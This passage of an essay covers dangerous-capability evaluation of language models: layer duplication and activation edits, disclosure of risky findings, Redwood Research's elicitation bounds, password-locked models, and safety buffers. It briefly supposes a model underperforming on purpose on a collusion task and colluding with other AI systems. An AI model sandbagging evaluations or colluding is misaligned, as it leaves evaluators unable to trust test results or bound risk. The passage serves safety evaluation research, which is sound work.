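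Some researchers now advertise such improvements. Panuganti (2026) presents layer duplication as a free way to improve small models. Ng, a hobbyist, had described repeating layers in a 72-billion-parameter model, and that account led to at least two research papers within the year. Panuganti built on it, and it prompted Westerhoff and colleagues' first experiments. Neither paper confirmed a large, general gain, which suggests that publishing Ng's account did little harm and that open checking corrected some of the enthusiasm.

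Researchers can first share a risky finding with a few trusted colleagues, rather than publishing it in full or keeping it secret. This makes most sense for findings that could change how companies train their largest models. It makes much less sense for an edit whose effect a good prompt can match, because withholding the edit would protect very little and would keep it from people who test models for dangerous abilities.

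### What evaluators can conclude

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can do f and g, neither of which is dangerous alone, but fails the dangerous task g(f(x)). A user might still get the result by prompting for f and then g, or an edit might connect the two skills. If the model can't do g at all, the evaluator has more reason to be reassured, because a small edit can't hold a large body of missing knowledge.

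So evaluators have to test dangerous combinations directly. Because there are too many to test them all, evaluators have to start from particular harms, work out which skills each one would require, and give the model every kind of help a likely attacker would have.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains when such tests justify a claim about safety. It defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular setting. An evaluator chooses the measure, builds a similar task that is safe to test, gets the best performance she can from the model on that task, and uses the result to estimate the bound.

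Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. "Human-bounding elicitation" bounds what people could get from a model by prompting, modifying or fine-tuning it. "Generalization-bounding elicitation" bounds what the model might do in real use if something it encounters there unlocks behaviour that never appeared in testing. An attacker's representation edits fall under the first kind. The evaluator's team has to be at least as good at finding these edits as the attackers it stands in for.

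A hundred full-time contractors are probably more capable than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, but they can't match everyone who works on openly available models. Publishing a new edit helps the contractors because they can read about it as soon as the terrorists can. The company can then repeat its tests. It can also add protections if the model runs only on its servers, but it can't withdraw a model whose weights are already public.

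Redwood Research gives the example of a developer who has ten dangerous tasks, fine-tunes a model on five of them and tests it on the other five, which include colluding with other AI systems. If the model does badly at collusion, it may still be able to collude, because it might be underperforming on that task alone, and the training never covered it. Similarly, fine-tuning a model on some combinations of skills may not bring out the combination that matters.

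Experiments with password-locked models have a related limitation. The experimenter knows how well a locked model performs with its password, so she can tell whether her method recovered the whole ability. She has no such reference for a combination of skills that nobody has seen a model perform, and a method that works perfectly on locked models might still miss that combination.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that evaluators should use the best enhancements available when they test for dangerous capabilities, and should treat the result as a lower bound because someone may find a better enhancement later. They also conclude that developers can allow for this with a safety buffer, which means introducing protections before a model reaches the level the developers consider dangerous.

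Anthropic's 2023 safety framework had a buffer of this kind. A model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. At a 10% success rate, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The low bar therefore allows for repeated sampling as well as future enhancements.

The right size for a buffer depends on how quickly enhancements improve and how long a model stays in use. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements are equivalent to about tripling a model's training compute each year. At that rate, the increase would be equivalent to 1.7 times the original compute for a model that a company tests again after six months, and 9 times for a model whose weights have been public for two years. These figures are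 rough averages over all tasks, so a particular dangerous combination could become available much sooner or not at all.

Rules based only on training compute would miss such gains. Repeating a block of layers needs no training, and Davidson and colleagues note that fine-tuning for an enhancement typically costs less than 1% of the original training. Their five categories of enhancement (tools, prompts, programs that organise a model's work, ways of choosing between answers, and better training data) don't include edits to activations. An evaluator using that list would have to add such edits for any model whose weights an attacker could obtain.
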